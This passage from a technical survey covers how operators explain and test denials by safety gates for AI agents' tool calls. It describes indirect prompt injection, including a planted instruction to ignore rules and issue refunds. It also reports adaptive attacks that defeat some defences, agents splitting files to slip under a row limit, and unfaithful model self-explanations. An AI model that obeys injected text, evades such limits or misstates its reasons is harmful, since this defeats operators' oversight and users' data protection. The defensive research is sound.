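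Like the but-for test, changing one thing at a time misses overdetermination. If two web pages contain the same alarming sentence, each could appear to have no effect when removed alone. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method, which removes one piece of text at a time, doesn't capture effects that arise only when several pieces change together.

Testing combinations takes many runs. If the gate reads ten separate pieces of text and each version is run 50 times, removing each piece in turn takes 550 runs, including 50 with nothing removed. Removing each pair as well takes another 2,250. Halving the width of an interval takes four times as many runs.

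Several methods can reduce the number of reruns needed. Matton and colleagues pool results across questions in a statistical model, assuming that concepts of the same kind have effects of similar size. An operator could do the same across many denials that involved retrieved pages. If the provider reveals the probability of each answer, one run can replace 50, but Kim and colleagues note that commercial interfaces typically don't support the scoring they need, so they use a smaller open model as a stand-in. This assumes that the same text affects both models. *ExpGuard* (2026), which protects agents from corrupted records of past tasks, runs its counterfactual comparisons in advance and trains a model on the results, so it needs no reruns at decision time.

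### Gates that block because of a causal estimate

Some gates run these experiments themselves to decide whether to block a call. These gates are meant to stop indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file that the agent will read. If the auditor's page told agents to send a copy of every file to another address, an agent might obey. Three gate designs use different methods to test whether the user's request or the retrieved text caused the tool call.

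MELON reruns the agent's next step with a neutral request in place of the user's task. If the agent still makes a similar tool call, the call evidently didn't depend on the user's task, so MELON stops the agent.

**CausalArmor** measures how much each piece of text supports a proposed call. For a piece of text X, a call Y and the full context C,

Δ(X) = log P(Y given C) − log P(Y given C without X)

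divided by the length of the call. It acts when some piece of retrieved text has a higher score than the user's request, or comes within a chosen margin of it. Instead of refusing outright, it removes instructions from that text, hides the agent's later reasoning, and has the agent choose again.

**AttriGuard** keeps the user's task and weakens the commands in the retrieved text. For instance, it changes "You should send the report" to "The text states that the report should be sent." It then reruns the step and allows the original call only if the rerun produces a matching one. When the tool matches but the arguments differ, another language model judges whether the call still serves the user's task.

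All three papers used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. The figures below are averages over the attacks tested in each paper. They aren't a ranking, because the attacks and some of the agents' models differed.

| Guard and agent's model | Attacks that succeed, without → with the guard | Tasks completed when there is no attack | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MELON, GPT-4o | 16.1% → 0.2% | 80.4% → 68.0% | about twice the API cost |
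| CausalArmor, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.2% → 0.5% | 53.6% → 56.3% | 1.3 times the time |
| AttriGuard, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% → 0% | 57.6% → 67.4% | about 3 times the time |

These attacks were fixed in advance. AttriGuard's developers, He and colleagues, also let an attacker who knew the defence revise each attack up to 200 times, in 61 AgentDojo cases. The success rate against AttriGuard rose to 6.6% when the agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 9.8% when it ran on Llama 3.3. Against MELON, the success rate on Gemini rose from 0% to 82%. The developers ran this comparison themselves, so an independent test would be welcome, but the gap is very large. Kim and colleagues tested CausalArmor against a different adaptive attacker, which read the conversation and altered a shop's product database. CausalArmor reduced the share of successful attacks from 88.9% to 3.7%.

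False alarms matter as much to a requester. MELON wrongly flagged 9.3% of harmless tasks with GPT-4o. In every case, the user had asked the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues argue that such tasks are real security risks, and they may be right, but the user did ask for them.

For these gates, the causal estimate is itself the reason for the block. "The gate blocked this transfer because the agent no longer proposed it when we weakened the commands in the web page" accurately describes an AttriGuard decision and doesn't have to be reconstructed afterwards. It explains what caused the agent to propose the call, but it doesn't show that anyone attacked the agent or that the user would object to the transfer.

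### Influence without an attack

Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, tested how often what influences an agent's action differs from what authorizes it. In their main example, a user asks an agent to transfer money to Alice. If the user leaves out her account number, the agent has to look it up with a banking tool. The tool's output then strongly influences the transfer, even though the user chose the recipient.

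They built 24 cases of this kind and changed only whether the user or a legitimate tool supplied the necessary value. The published code didn't cover CausalArmor's scoring, so they rebuilt it from the paper. Moving the value from the user to the tool made the call look more like an attack in all 24 cases, with both scoring models they tried. At the threshold where retrieved text outweighs the user's request, the move could change the decision in 20 cases with one model and 18 with the other, always from "allow" to "flag".

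Calls the user hadn't authorised scored worse on average than authorised ones, so the score did contain information about real attacks. But the harmless change of source moved the score more, on average, than the change from an authorised call to an unauthorised one. A threshold that avoided every false alarm caught only 12 of 48 unauthorised calls with one model and 18 of 48 with the other.

AttriGuard did no better on these cases. It blocked 113 of 240 authorised calls (47%) and 87 of 240 unauthorised ones (36%), though the true difference could go either way. AttriGuard automatically passes any call that exactly matches one from the rerun, and it passed 138 unauthorised calls this way, compared with 70 authorised ones. The later review by a language model was stricter on unauthorised calls, but fewer of them reached it. Ahad and colleagues designed the cases to expose this confusion, so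 47% isn't an estimate of how often AttriGuard blocks legitimate calls in ordinary use.

The results also suggest a form of recourse. If the user types Alice's account number into the request, instead of leaving the agent to find it, the same transfer looks less like an attack. The gate could tell the user to do this, which would be much more useful than the message "possible prompt injection". By typing the number, the user would also confirm the detail an attacker would most like to change.

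In a separate test, agents usually recovered from correct blocks but not from mistaken ones. The test used 14 ordinary tasks with conflicting instructions planted in the retrieved text. AttriGuard blocked 13 unauthorised proposals, and in 12 of those runs the agent went on to do what the user wanted. It also blocked nine proposals that matched the user's wishes, and all nine runs ended without the authorised result. When AttriGuard blocks a proposal, it sends the agent an empty result with a warning to focus on the user's task. This doesn't help an agent that was already doing that, so a person may have to step in.

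### The gate's own account of its decision

Asking a language model why it denied a call takes much less compute than running it a hundred times. The answer will usually sound reasonable, but the model may write it without having access to the causes of its decision. The answer is faithful to the extent that it reflects those causes.

Matton and colleagues give a clear example of an unfaithful explanation. They asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the 26-year-old woman over the 54-year-old man in 74% of runs. When they swapped the candidates' genders and left everything else the same, it chose the woman, who was now the 54-year-old, in 70% of runs. Its explanations mentioned age, traits and skills, but never gender.

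To measure this more generally, they compare two numbers for each concept in a question. The first is the concept's causal effect, which is how much the distribution of answers changes when they change the concept. They measure that change with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The second is how often the model's explanations imply that the concept mattered. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two.

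We can apply the first number to the auditor's file. Removing the web page changed the denial rate from 0.82 to 0.24, so the page's effect is

0.24 ln(0.24/0.82) + 0.76 ln(0.76/0.18) ≈ 0.80

Suppose that adding a signature would lower the denial rate only from 0.82 to 0.78. By the same formula, the signature's effect is about 0.005. If nine in ten of the gate's explanations cited the missing signature as the cause and one in ten mentioned the page, a requester who relied on them would go to find a manager for almost no benefit.

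Matton and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on questions about social bias and medicine. On the social bias questions, they found that some explanations hid the influence of social bias and others hid the influence of the models' safety measures. On the medical questions, some explanations were misleading about which evidence had affected the answer. The safety finding is more relevant here, because a model that screens an agent's calls may deny one because it was trained to be cautious, then cite company policy as the reason.

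In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested models' counterfactual explanations by asking them to edit an input so that their own decision would change, then giving them the edited input. The edits usually worked but were much larger than necessary, so a requester who followed such advice would do unnecessary work. When asked for the smallest edit that would work, the models tended to make changes too small to alter the decision, so the requester would be refused again.

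Other results are more encouraging. Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations*, compared dozens of models by inserting words into questions and checking whether the models' explanations mentioned the insertions that affected their answers. Larger and more capable models gave more faithful explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that reading a model's explanation helps an observer predict its answers to related questions, and helps more than reading explanations written by other models. This suggests that models have some knowledge of their own behaviour that outsiders lack, although a minority of the explanations were seriously misleading.

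These findings are compatible because an explanation can improve predictions on average and still be wrong about a particular denial or about how much has to change. None of these studies tested a gate for agents' tool calls, where prompt injection is an additional risk. He et al. warn that an agent compromised this way may invent a justification for its harmful action. A gate that reads the same injected text could also be manipulated, and so could its explanation.

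It is safest to treat the gate's stated reason as a suggestion about what to test. If the stated reason is that a signature would have been enough, the operator can add a signature to a copy of the request and run the gate on it. One approval isn't enough evidence if the gate sometimes allows the original request. If the gate approves the changed request 59 times in a row, the operator can be 95% confident that the gate allows it at least 95% of the time.

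### Extracting rules from a model that judges

An operator can learn little about the next denial from an explanation of one, even a well-tested explanation. In *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025) try to recover a readable policy from a language model that judges text. They tested their method on models that decide whether a prompt is harmful, a task similar to a model gate's.

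Their first algorithm, CLoVE, explains one decision in the form "this verdict BECAUSE of these concepts DESPITE those". In one example, a judge wrongly labelled a question about cutting the heads off fish for cooking as harmful. CLoVE works in three steps:

1. A separate language model suggests concepts that support each possible verdict. "Cutting off heads" supports "harmful", and "culinary context" supports "harmless".
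2. A method called LIME finds the words that most affected the judge, by removing words and observing how the verdict changes. Here "cut off" pushed towards "harmful", and "fish" and "cooking" pushed towards "harmless".
3. Another language model discards any concept that those words don't support.

The DESPITE part is especially useful to an operator because it lists considerations that favoured the other verdict but weren't enough. For the auditor's file, an explanation might read "denied BECAUSE of personal data and an unfamiliar recipient DESPITE a stated audit purpose". An operator who thinks audits should be allowed can see that the gate's instructions need to say so.

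The second algorithm, GloVE, combines many such explanations into a short list of rules. It starts with a graph whose points are concepts and whose links connect concepts from opposite sides of the same explanation. It then groups similar concepts that support the same verdict and has a language model propose labels for each group. A scoring program checks how many of the group's concepts each label covers, and GloVE keeps the best label. In the paper's illustration, "term 'choke' used" becomes part of "violent terminology", and "judo manoeuvre" becomes part of "sports context". GloVE keeps the links when it merges concepts, so in the final rule, violent terminology still leads to a verdict of "harmful" despite the sports context.

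Gajcin and colleagues report that, on seven datasets of harmful content, the extracted rules closely matched the judge's decisions and did better than the alternatives tested. In a user study, the rules only slightly improved people's understanding and satisfaction.

The word "verifiable" can mislead here, because CLoVE's algorithm only uses a language model to check whether the influential words support each concept. Gajcin and colleagues say that CLoVE checks whether its concepts are enough to flip the outcome, but the algorithm they set out never changes a concept and runs the judge again. An operator can add that test. If one extracted rule is that the gate denies personal data sent to unfamiliar recipients, the operator can write matched requests that differ only in the recipient and compare the denial rates, as with the web page.

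Once the operator has extracted rules, the exact methods for listing reasons and repairs can be used again, but their results are exact only for those rules and approximate for the gate. If the rules match the gate on 95% of past requests, the other 5% may well include the unusual cases that people ask about most, so it is still worth running the gate on any repair before passing it on.

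## Re-running the agent and the policy: earlier steps, other rules

The methods so far take the tool call as given and explain why the gate denied it. The operator may also want to know why the agent proposed sending 5,000 rows of personal data. After several similar denials, the company may consider changing the policy and want to know what a different one would have done. An operator can investigate the first question by re-running the agent from an earlier step, and the second by applying new rules to old requests.

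### Replaying the agent from an earlier step

Suppose the agent took four steps:

1. It read the audit request.
2. It exported the full customer records, although the export tool also offers an anonymised summary by postcode, which has only 500 rows.
3. It wrote a covering note.
4. It proposed sending the file, and the gate denied the call.

The denial came at step 4, but by then the agent had only the full records to send. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, argues that an agent usually decides on a harmful action at an earlier step than the one that carries it out. In Shah's example, a customer's message tells a support agent to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. A developer who blamed the refund call would miss the decision one step earlier.

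Having a language model read the transcript and pick out the responsible step works badly. On a benchmark called Who&When, according to Shah, the best accuracy is only about 14%. Shah's open-source tool, also called Causal Agent Replay, runs experiments instead. It treats the run as a structural causal model. At each step, the language model draws an action from a distribution that depends on everything it has read so far, and the tool's reply becomes part of what it reads next. A function supplied by the user then scores the outcome from 0 to 1. The user can intervene on any step in five ways:

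- draw the agent's action again from the same model, with nothing else changed
- force a particular action
- replace what a tool returned
- edit the instructions and messages the agent had read
- switch to a different model from that step onwards

The agent then continues to the end, making each later decision anew. The tool repeats this many times and reports how often the bad outcome occurs, with a confidence interval.

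For the auditor's file, the bad outcome is a denial. Suppose the operator redraws each step 100 times and gets these results:

| Step redrawn | Continuations that end in a denial |
|---|---|
| 1. Reading the request | 41 of 100 |
| 2. Exporting the records | 40 of 100 |
| 3. Writing the note | 100 of 100 |
| 4. Proposing the transfer | 100 of 100 |

Redrawing the export decision avoids the denial in 60% of continuations, with a 95% interval from about 50% to 69%. Redrawing step 1 seems to work just as well, but only because every continuation from step 1 redraws the export decision too. We therefore can't tell from the size of an effect where the run went wrong. Shah's "point-of-commitment" rule selects the latest step whose effect is still clearly different from zero, which here is the export. After that step, no new decision by the agent would have avoided the denial.

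The other interventions can show why the agent made that choice. If the audit request mentioned that auditors like complete records, the operator can delete that sentence and see whether the agent exports the summary more often.

### When two steps are involved

Some failures happen only when two steps both go wrong. Shah's tool handles these with Shapley values, treating steps as the players. It keeps the original actions at some steps, resamples the others, and measures how often the run fails.

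Shah tested this on an artificial model with known causes. The run failed only if two particular steps both went wrong, and the correct values added up to 0.91. The tool gave those steps 0.44 and 0.45, and an irrelevant step about 0. Redrawing one step at a time would have overcounted. The total of 0.91 implies that each step goes wrong in 30% of redraws, so redrawing from the earlier step lowers the failure rate by 0.91 and redrawing the later one lowers it by 0.70. These add up to 1.61, much more than the correct total.

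A gate with several prohibitions tends to produce the opposite pattern, in which either step alone is enough for a denial. Suppose the export tool's anonymised version keeps all 5,000 rows, so the file also needs a signature. The agent exported the full records and later did not ask the manager to sign. When these steps are redrawn, the agent anonymises the data 60% of the time and, independently, asks for the signature 50% of the time. The manager always agrees.

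| Redrawn from | Denied |
|---|---|
| The export | 70% |
| The decision about the signature | 100% |

The export is the cause under the point-of-commitment rule. But if the operator makes the agent always anonymise, half of its runs will still end in a denial because it doesn't ask for a signature. Shapley values avoid this mistake by assigning 0.15 to each step. This is overdetermination again, but between steps instead of facts.

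Shah's published tests cover one pivotal step and one failure that requires two mistakes, both in small artificial models. They show that the calculations work, but they do not measure how well the tool finds causes in the long runs of real agents.

### Searching for a repair

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) looks for a small correction to one step that would have made a failed run succeed. The system shows a language model the step and its context, tells it that the run failed, and asks for three corrected versions. For each correction, it recomputes the later steps and checks the result. A step's causal responsibility score is 1 if at least one correction turns the failure into a success, and 0 otherwise.

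If several corrections work, the system keeps the one most like the original. It measures similarity mainly by the share of tokens (words or parts of words) that match in the same position. If each word is one token, changing "export full records" to "export anonymised records" scores 2/3.

They tested the system on four sets of tasks:

| Tasks | Failed runs | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 330 | 173 (52.4%) |
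| Short programs (MBPP) | 488 | 201 (41.2%) |
| Web-search questions (SealQA Hard) | 146 | 32 (21.9%) |
| Medical browsing (MedBrowseComp) | 335 | 149 (44.5%) |
| All | 1,299 | 555 (42.7%) |

These figures are uncertain for several reasons. For the two web-based sets, a language model predicted whether each repair would work, and nobody re-ran the task. After checking 30 repairs from each set by hand, Bonagiri and colleagues lowered the rates to 19.9% and 38.4%. The prompt for repairs also contained the correct answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. Leaving the answer out lowered the rate by 21 percentage points on the web-search questions and 6 on medical browsing. For the programming tasks, the paper's counts of passes and failures add up to more than its stated total.

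On those programming tasks, asking a model to improve its own program repaired 80.3% of failures, although it usually changed much more of the program. *CausalFlow*'s advantage there is that it shows which step to change.

A score of 1 means only that a correction can work, even if it often fails. In the example with the signature, forcing the agent to anonymise the file leads to an allowed transfer only half the time. If the later steps are redrawn for each of three such corrections, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. The export would therefore probably score 1, and the operator might adopt a repair that fails half the time.

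### What changes when the outcome is a denial

The tools from Shah and from Bonagiri and colleagues are meant for agents that fail at a task, and neither paper tests them on a gate's denials. Denials are easier to score because a gate with written rules gives an exact verdict, whereas a language model used as a judge, Shah warns, adds errors of its own. The operator can also get the gate's verdict without sending anything.

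However, a denial may be exactly what the company wanted, whereas a failed task is always a bad result. An agent could avoid the denial by giving up, sending the file to an inside address, or splitting it into ten smaller files, and all of these would look like improvements if the operator counted only denials. It is better to count three outcomes: the gate denied the call, the gate allowed a call with the same goal features, or the agent did something else. For the auditor's file, a repair should count as successful only if the auditor receives the file in a way the rules allow.

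The operator also has to decide when to stop each continuation. Stopping at the gate's first decision is enough to show why the agent proposed the call, but the requester may care more about whether the agent would have recovered, which requires letting it continue.

### Where replay breaks down

The gate stopped the transfer, but the agent's earlier steps may have had real effects. Re-running them could create another export of customer data or send the manager a hundred requests for a signature. Shah leaves tools with side effects out of scope and uses mocked tools that return prepared replies, so the results depend on those replies. If the mocked manager always signs, for example, asking for a signature looks more useful than it is.

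In their survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, Liu and Li (2026) place changing a step and re-running it among the strongest kinds of evidence about what that step contributed. They note that the text of a run is often not enough to restore its circumstances, because external services change, some operations can't be undone, and parts of the system's state may never appear in the text. In such cases, a faithful replay needs the random seeds and snapshots of the environment.

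Replays also take a lot of computation. Redrawing every step of a 20-step run 100 times, and continuing to the end each time, takes 21,000 agent steps. An operator who can't replay every denial should choose which ones to replay at random, because the most striking cases may be unusual. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) proves that random selection, with a suitable correction, recovers the average difference between two choices even if researchers replay only some of the decisions. Recording the information needed for replays can also reduce accuracy. Bonagiri and colleagues had their agent label each step and what it depended on, and it initially scored 75.0% on school arithmetic, compared with 88.1% for ordinary step-by-step answers. Repairs raised its accuracy to 88.1%.

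A replacement step may also be one the agent would never have taken. *CausalFlow* gets its corrections from a model that is told the run failed, information the agent didn't have at the time. Redrawing from the agent's own model avoids this problem but can hide the effect of a step the agent almost always takes. If the agent exports full records in 999 runs out of 1,000, then 100 redraws will probably all end in a denial, and the export will seem not to matter. Both tests are therefore worth running. If forcing the summary gets the file through but redrawing almost never does, the export matters and the agent consistently makes the wrong choice. The operator should then change the agent's instructions, since trying again will rarely help.

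### Questioning a simulator, or the agent's plan

In the experiments so far, a person or a fixed procedure chooses what to change. In *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025) give that job to a language model. Their system, AXIS, explains the behaviour of simulated self-driving cars. The language model can add a vehicle, remove one, make one behave differently, or query what a vehicle was doing at a given time. The simulator runs the changed scene, and the model uses the result to revise its explanation, for up to ten rounds. In one scene, a car moves into the left lane. If the model removes the car merging from the side, the first car no longer needs to move, so the explanation cites the merging car.

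AXIS was tested with five language models on ten driving scenes. Another language model, Claude 3.5, compared the explanations with ones written by experts. AXIS raised the correctness scores of all five models by 7.7% to 17.8%. For four of the models, it also helped Claude predict where a car was heading, but for three, Claude's predictions of the car's next action became less accurate.

These gains are uncertain. With GPT-4.1, for instance, the correctness score rose from 3.00 to 3.23 on a five-point scale, but each score had a standard error of about 0.3. The reported scores also come from the best round for each question, chosen using Claude's own ratings. This favours AXIS, because the baseline had only one attempt.

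An operator could build something similar for a blocked call by connecting a language model to a copy of the gate and a set of mocked tools. The model would propose experiments, such as removing a web page or adding a signature, and the gate would return the results. The explanation would still depend on which experiments the model chose. DeepSeek-V3, which made less use of the queries that change or remove a vehicle, had the lowest correctness score with AXIS.

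Some agents work from an explicit plan that an operator can inspect directly. A Markov decision process describes a decision problem by its possible states, the available actions, the probability that each action leads to each new state, and the rewards. The agent calculates which action has the highest expected reward over time. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) turns that calculation into a structural causal model, so that the facts of the situation, the probabilities or the rewards can each count as causes of the agent's choice. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2022) had already described the method, which draws a graph of the calculation, arranges it in layers, removes whatever is irrelevant to the question, and searches the rest for causes.

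Suppose such an agent expects a reward of 10 if the gate lets the full records through, and 6 for sending an anonymised version that will certainly pass. It believes the gate denies full records 20% of the time, so sending them has an expected reward of 0.8 × 10 = 8, and it tries to send them. If we set the believed denial rate to 50%, the expected reward falls to 5 and the agent anonymises. It also anonymises if we keep its belief at 20% and cut the reward for full records from 10 to 7, because 0.8 × 7 = 5.6. The operator can therefore stop these proposals either by correcting the agent's belief about the gate or by rewarding complete data less.

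Nashed and colleagues report that participants in a user study significantly preferred their method's explanations to those from existing heuristic methods, though a preferred explanation isn't necessarily more accurate. The larger obstacle is that most agents built on language models have no table of rewards and probabilities to inspect. The main algorithm, Mean RESP, can also analyse a neural network's inputs, but its explanations then can't include rewards or probabilities that the network doesn't represent explicitly.

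### What a decision record has to hold

To find out what another policy would have decided, the operator needs a good record of the original decision but doesn't need to run the agent again. *Faramesh* (2026), which describes a gate for agents, treats each decision as a function of the action, the policy and the state of the system, including approvals, budgets and counts of earlier calls. The record has to preserve all of these as they were at the time:

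| Part of the record | For the auditor's file |
|---|---|
| Action | send the file to the auditor |
| Facts | outside address, personal data, 5,000 rows, no approval |
| Source of each fact | for example, the approvals system |
| Policy version | a code identifying the exact rules in force |
| Time | when the gate read the facts |
| Decision | denied under Rules 1 and 2 |

The time matters because facts change. If the manager signs the file the next day, a replay that looks up the approval again will find a signature and wrongly show that Rule 2 never applied.

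The gate in *Faramesh* also converts each call to a standard form before deciding whether to allow it. If one agent asks to "deploy" a service to "prod" and another asks to "release" it to "production", both requests get the same record. Without this step, a replay could produce different decisions for the same request if it were worded differently.

VeriWeave Govern, the gate developed by Mohsenzadegan and colleagues, identifies each policy version by a hash, a short code computed from the policy that changes if anyone edits it. It also chains the records together:

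hᵢ = SHA256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ Rᵢ)

Here Rᵢ is the new record, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous record's hash, and SHA256 is a standard hash function, applied to the two joined together. Anyone who alters an old record also has to recompute every later hash. An attacker who controls the whole store could do that, so the company needs to sign the hashes or keep a copy of the latest one elsewhere.

A complete record of the old decision may still lack facts needed to test a new policy. If a proposed Rule 3 depends on the country where the company collected the data, and nobody recorded the country, replay can't apply the rule. A first-match gate is more likely to leave such gaps, because it may never look up the approval once Rule 1 fires. An operator who expects the policy to change should record more facts than the current rules use. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) proposes checking logs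 for this problem in advance. It scores each recorded decision against six preconditions for replay and treats missing evidence as a finding in itself.

### Running a new policy on old requests

Mohsenzadegan and colleagues distinguish two uses of an old record. Historical replay applies the policy in force at the time to show whether the gate's decision was correct under that policy. Re-execution runs the saved inputs through the current software to show how that software handles them.

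An operator can also run a proposed policy on the saved requests and list every decision that changes. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues call this list a decision diff. It groups the affected requests by whether they would now be allowed, sent for review or denied. The list is often more informative than the policy edit, because a small edit can change hundreds of decisions.

Their counterfactual certificates can be used as further tests, because each one also records the policy version and the supporting and missing evidence. Suppose the certificate for the auditor's file shows that the gate would allow it with anonymised data and a signature. The operator can rerun that change before each policy update. If it no longer works, the operator needs to tell any requester who received that advice. The certificate doesn't authorise anything, so the gate still has to evaluate the new request.

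The gate made the correct decision in 98.9% of 60,000 synthetic test cases and never allowed a request that it should have stopped. When Mohsenzadegan and colleagues removed its ability to apply the policy version in force at the relevant time, accuracy fell to 91.6%, and it wrongly allowed 6.7% of all cases. The benchmark's correct answers come from an artificial policy based on the same ideas about evidence and review as the gate, so the results show that the gate implements those ideas well but don't show whether they suit a real company.

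A separate set of 150 constructed cases, based on EU and Austrian rules, was harder. Two people labelled the cases independently and agreed on every one. VeriWeave Govern matched their labels on 80% of the cases, and in all 30 errors it sent a request for review when both people would have allowed it. A language model, Gemma 4 31B, matched them on 97.3%. Neither system allowed anything it should have stopped. All these figures measure the gate's decisions, so they don't show whether the certificates help operators or whether a decision diff predicts what will happen after a policy change.

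### How agents react to the change

An old request shows what an agent did under the old policy, but the agent might have behaved differently under a new one, particularly after a denial.

Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, separates the gate's decision from the agent's reaction. Agents running on five small open models read content with planted instructions. Hagverdiyev saved each agent's next request and submitted the same request under four authorisation schemes. One scheme gave the agent broad access, and the other three limited it to the actions and resources its task needed. The agents made 2,054 requests that went beyond their tasks. The broad scheme carried out 1,649 of them, and the limited schemes none. Since the request was identical each time, the difference must come from the schemes.

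Each agent made one more decision after a denial, but Hagverdiyev could not compare these decisions in the same way because the denial had changed what the agent read. Under the simplest of the limited schemes, the agents continued safely after 1,766 of the 2,054 denials (86%), either by making a permitted call that succeeded or by making no call. The share varied from 54% for one model to 100% for another. Agents therefore respond differently to the same kind of denial, and a log recorded under the old policy doesn't contain those responses.

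This matters for the auditor's company if it considers lowering the limit in Rule 2 from 1,000 rows to 400. Suppose agents tried to send 1,000 files last month and the current policy stopped 100 of them. A replay of the same requests shows the new policy would have stopped 300, so the decision diff predicts 200 more blocked files.

The company adopts the new limit, and agents respond by splitting 150 of those 200 files into halves small enough to pass. The new policy then stops only 150 files a month. If V(P, Q) is the number of files that policy P stops when agents make the requests Q, the effect of the change is

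[V(new, Q_old) − V(old, Q_old)] + [V(new, Q_new) − V(new, Q_old)]
= (300 − 100) + (150 − 300)
= 50

where Q_old and Q_new are the requests agents make under the old and new policies. The decision diff gives the 200. The agents' reaction removes 150 of it, and no replay of old requests can reveal that.

Replaying past requests can also underestimate the effect of relaxing a rule. Agents may already be splitting files to stay under the limit of 1,000. If the company replays last month's requests with no limit, the results will show many small files that both policies allow, but not that agents would have sent those files whole.

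Replay in robotics has the same weakness. *D'BEAST* (2026) explains a driving agent's behaviour by replaying its recorded training without certain bad experiences. The replay is exact for the recorded data, but it doesn't model how the agent would have explored differently if it had trained without those experiences.

Shadow mode, a common next step, logs the new policy's decisions on live requests but enforces only the old policy. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues recommend it before a company starts enforcing a new policy on a few well-understood kinds of action. It catches gaps in the rules and uses current requests, but the agents still receive only the old policy's denials. Its prediction for the new row limit would therefore be wrong for the same reason as the replay's.

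The company could learn more by running agents on the same tasks in a test environment, once under each policy. This would show some of the splitting before any real data was at risk. It wouldn't show how people adapt over several weeks, for instance by rewriting their instructions to the agents.

To measure the full effect, the company can randomly assign new tasks to the old or the new policy. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in everything except the policy, so the company can attribute a difference in results to the policy, including the agents' reactions to it. Suppose each group has 1,000 tasks with one file each, and the old policy stops 100 files while the new one stops 150. The new policy's stop rate is 5 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 8. The 20-point increase predicted by the decision diff is far outside that range.

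The company should assign whole tasks, not individual calls, to the old or new policy. Otherwise, an agent blocked by the new policy could resubmit the file and be judged by the old one. If agents share notes, or one team writes instructions for many of them, it is safer to assign whole teams, although the company will then need more data for an equally precise result. The company should also count other outcomes besides stopped files. In this example, the number of split files would show that the new limit mostly changed how the data left the company.

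The company can also run both policies on every task, enforcing the assigned one and running the other in shadow mode. It can then calculate the two parts of the effect separately and see how much the agents' behaviour changed.

Random assignment is appropriate only if the company is willing to enforce either policy. A tighter row limit is a reasonable candidate. To test a looser rule on personal data, the company can first have a person review the newly permitted files, so that a mistake in the new rule doesn't immediately release them.

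## When a language model writes the explanation

A gate with written rules records a denial as a rule number or a reason code. Few requesters can understand these, so an operator may have a language model turn the record into sentences. Unlike a model gate that explains its own decisions, this model has no part in the decision, so anyone who has the rules can check its explanation exactly.

For the auditor's file, the model might write, "The gate denied this transfer because the file contains personal data and the address is outside the company." The explanation is true, but Rule 2 would still block the transfer if the file were anonymised. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V measured how often language models write explanations like this.

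### Twenty models, 420 denials

The test used the seven simplified rule systems for which Arunkumar V had counted how often one reason is enough. Each system supplied 30 denials with a single reason and 30 with several, 420 cases in all. The prompt gave the model the request, the decision, the policy and a sentence on how the rules combine, then asked for two to four sentences for an audit log. Each model answered every prompt five times. Over all the prompts tested, the 20 models wrote 141,750 explanations. The last column gives the range across models for the basic prompt, on denials with several reasons:

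| Models | Cases | Explanations | Explanations that give recourse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 open models, 8 to 21 billion parameters | 420 | 118,650 | 23% to 70% |
| 4 open models, 27 to 32 billion parameters | 210 | 10,500 | 44% to 97% |
| 5 commercial frontier models | 210 | 12,600 | 92% to 99% |

Another language model, Qwen3-14B, read each explanation and listed the facts cited as reasons. A program then scored the explanation on recourse validity, which is whether some change to those facts would get the same request allowed.

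A mistake in the list could change the verdict, so Arunkumar V labelled 200 explanations by hand. The hand-made and machine-made lists led to the same verdict for 95% of them. When the verdicts differed, the one based on the machine-made list was usually too lenient, with eight explanations passing only on that list and one passing only on the hand-made list. A second model repeated the extraction on a sample of explanations from every model and mostly agreed with the first. One person's labels are weaker evidence than several people's, but errors of this size can't explain a range from 23% to 99%.

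Explanations get worse as independent reasons accumulate. The table gives the average share that were recourse-valid:

| Reasons, with the goal fixed | Small open models | Open models with reasoning on | Frontier models | Facts in the smallest repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 59% | 97% | 99% | 1.9 |
| 3 | 33% | 92% | 98% | 2.9 |
| 4 or more | 12% | 76% | 84% | 4.5 |

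When there are four or more reasons, a valid explanation has to cite four or five facts on average, and leaving out one can make it fail. The bottom row covers only 34 cases, so its figures are less certain than the others.

Models also need to see the rules. An operator might show the model only the request and the decision, perhaps to keep the policy confidential. Arunkumar V tried this with Gemma-4-31B, the best of the open models, and its rate fell from 97% to 58%, and from 100% to 15% on public housing.

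### Why a check for true reasons misses the failure

An obvious way to check an explanation is to see whether the reason it gives appears in the gate's own trace. Arunkumar V calls this fidelity and uses the AUROC to measure how well it identifies explanations that give recourse. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen valid explanation scores higher than a randomly chosen invalid one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect check gives 1.

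For denials with a single reason, fidelity works very well, with an AUROC of 0.93 for the small open models. For denials with several reasons, the AUROC over all 20 models is 0.49. Three possible explanations of the auditor's denial show why:

| Facts the explanation cites | Gives a full reason | Gives recourse |
|---|---|---|
| outside address, personal data | yes | no |
| personal data, missing signature | no | yes |
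| all four facts | yes | yes |

The first explanation passes the fidelity check but leaves the requester stuck, while the second fails the check even though it identifies a repair. When there is only one reason for a denial, an explanation that cites it in full always includes a fact that would reverse the denial if changed, unless the goal forces the denial by itself. Passing the check and identifying a repair therefore go together in that case. When there are several reasons and they share no facts, an explanation can do one without the other.

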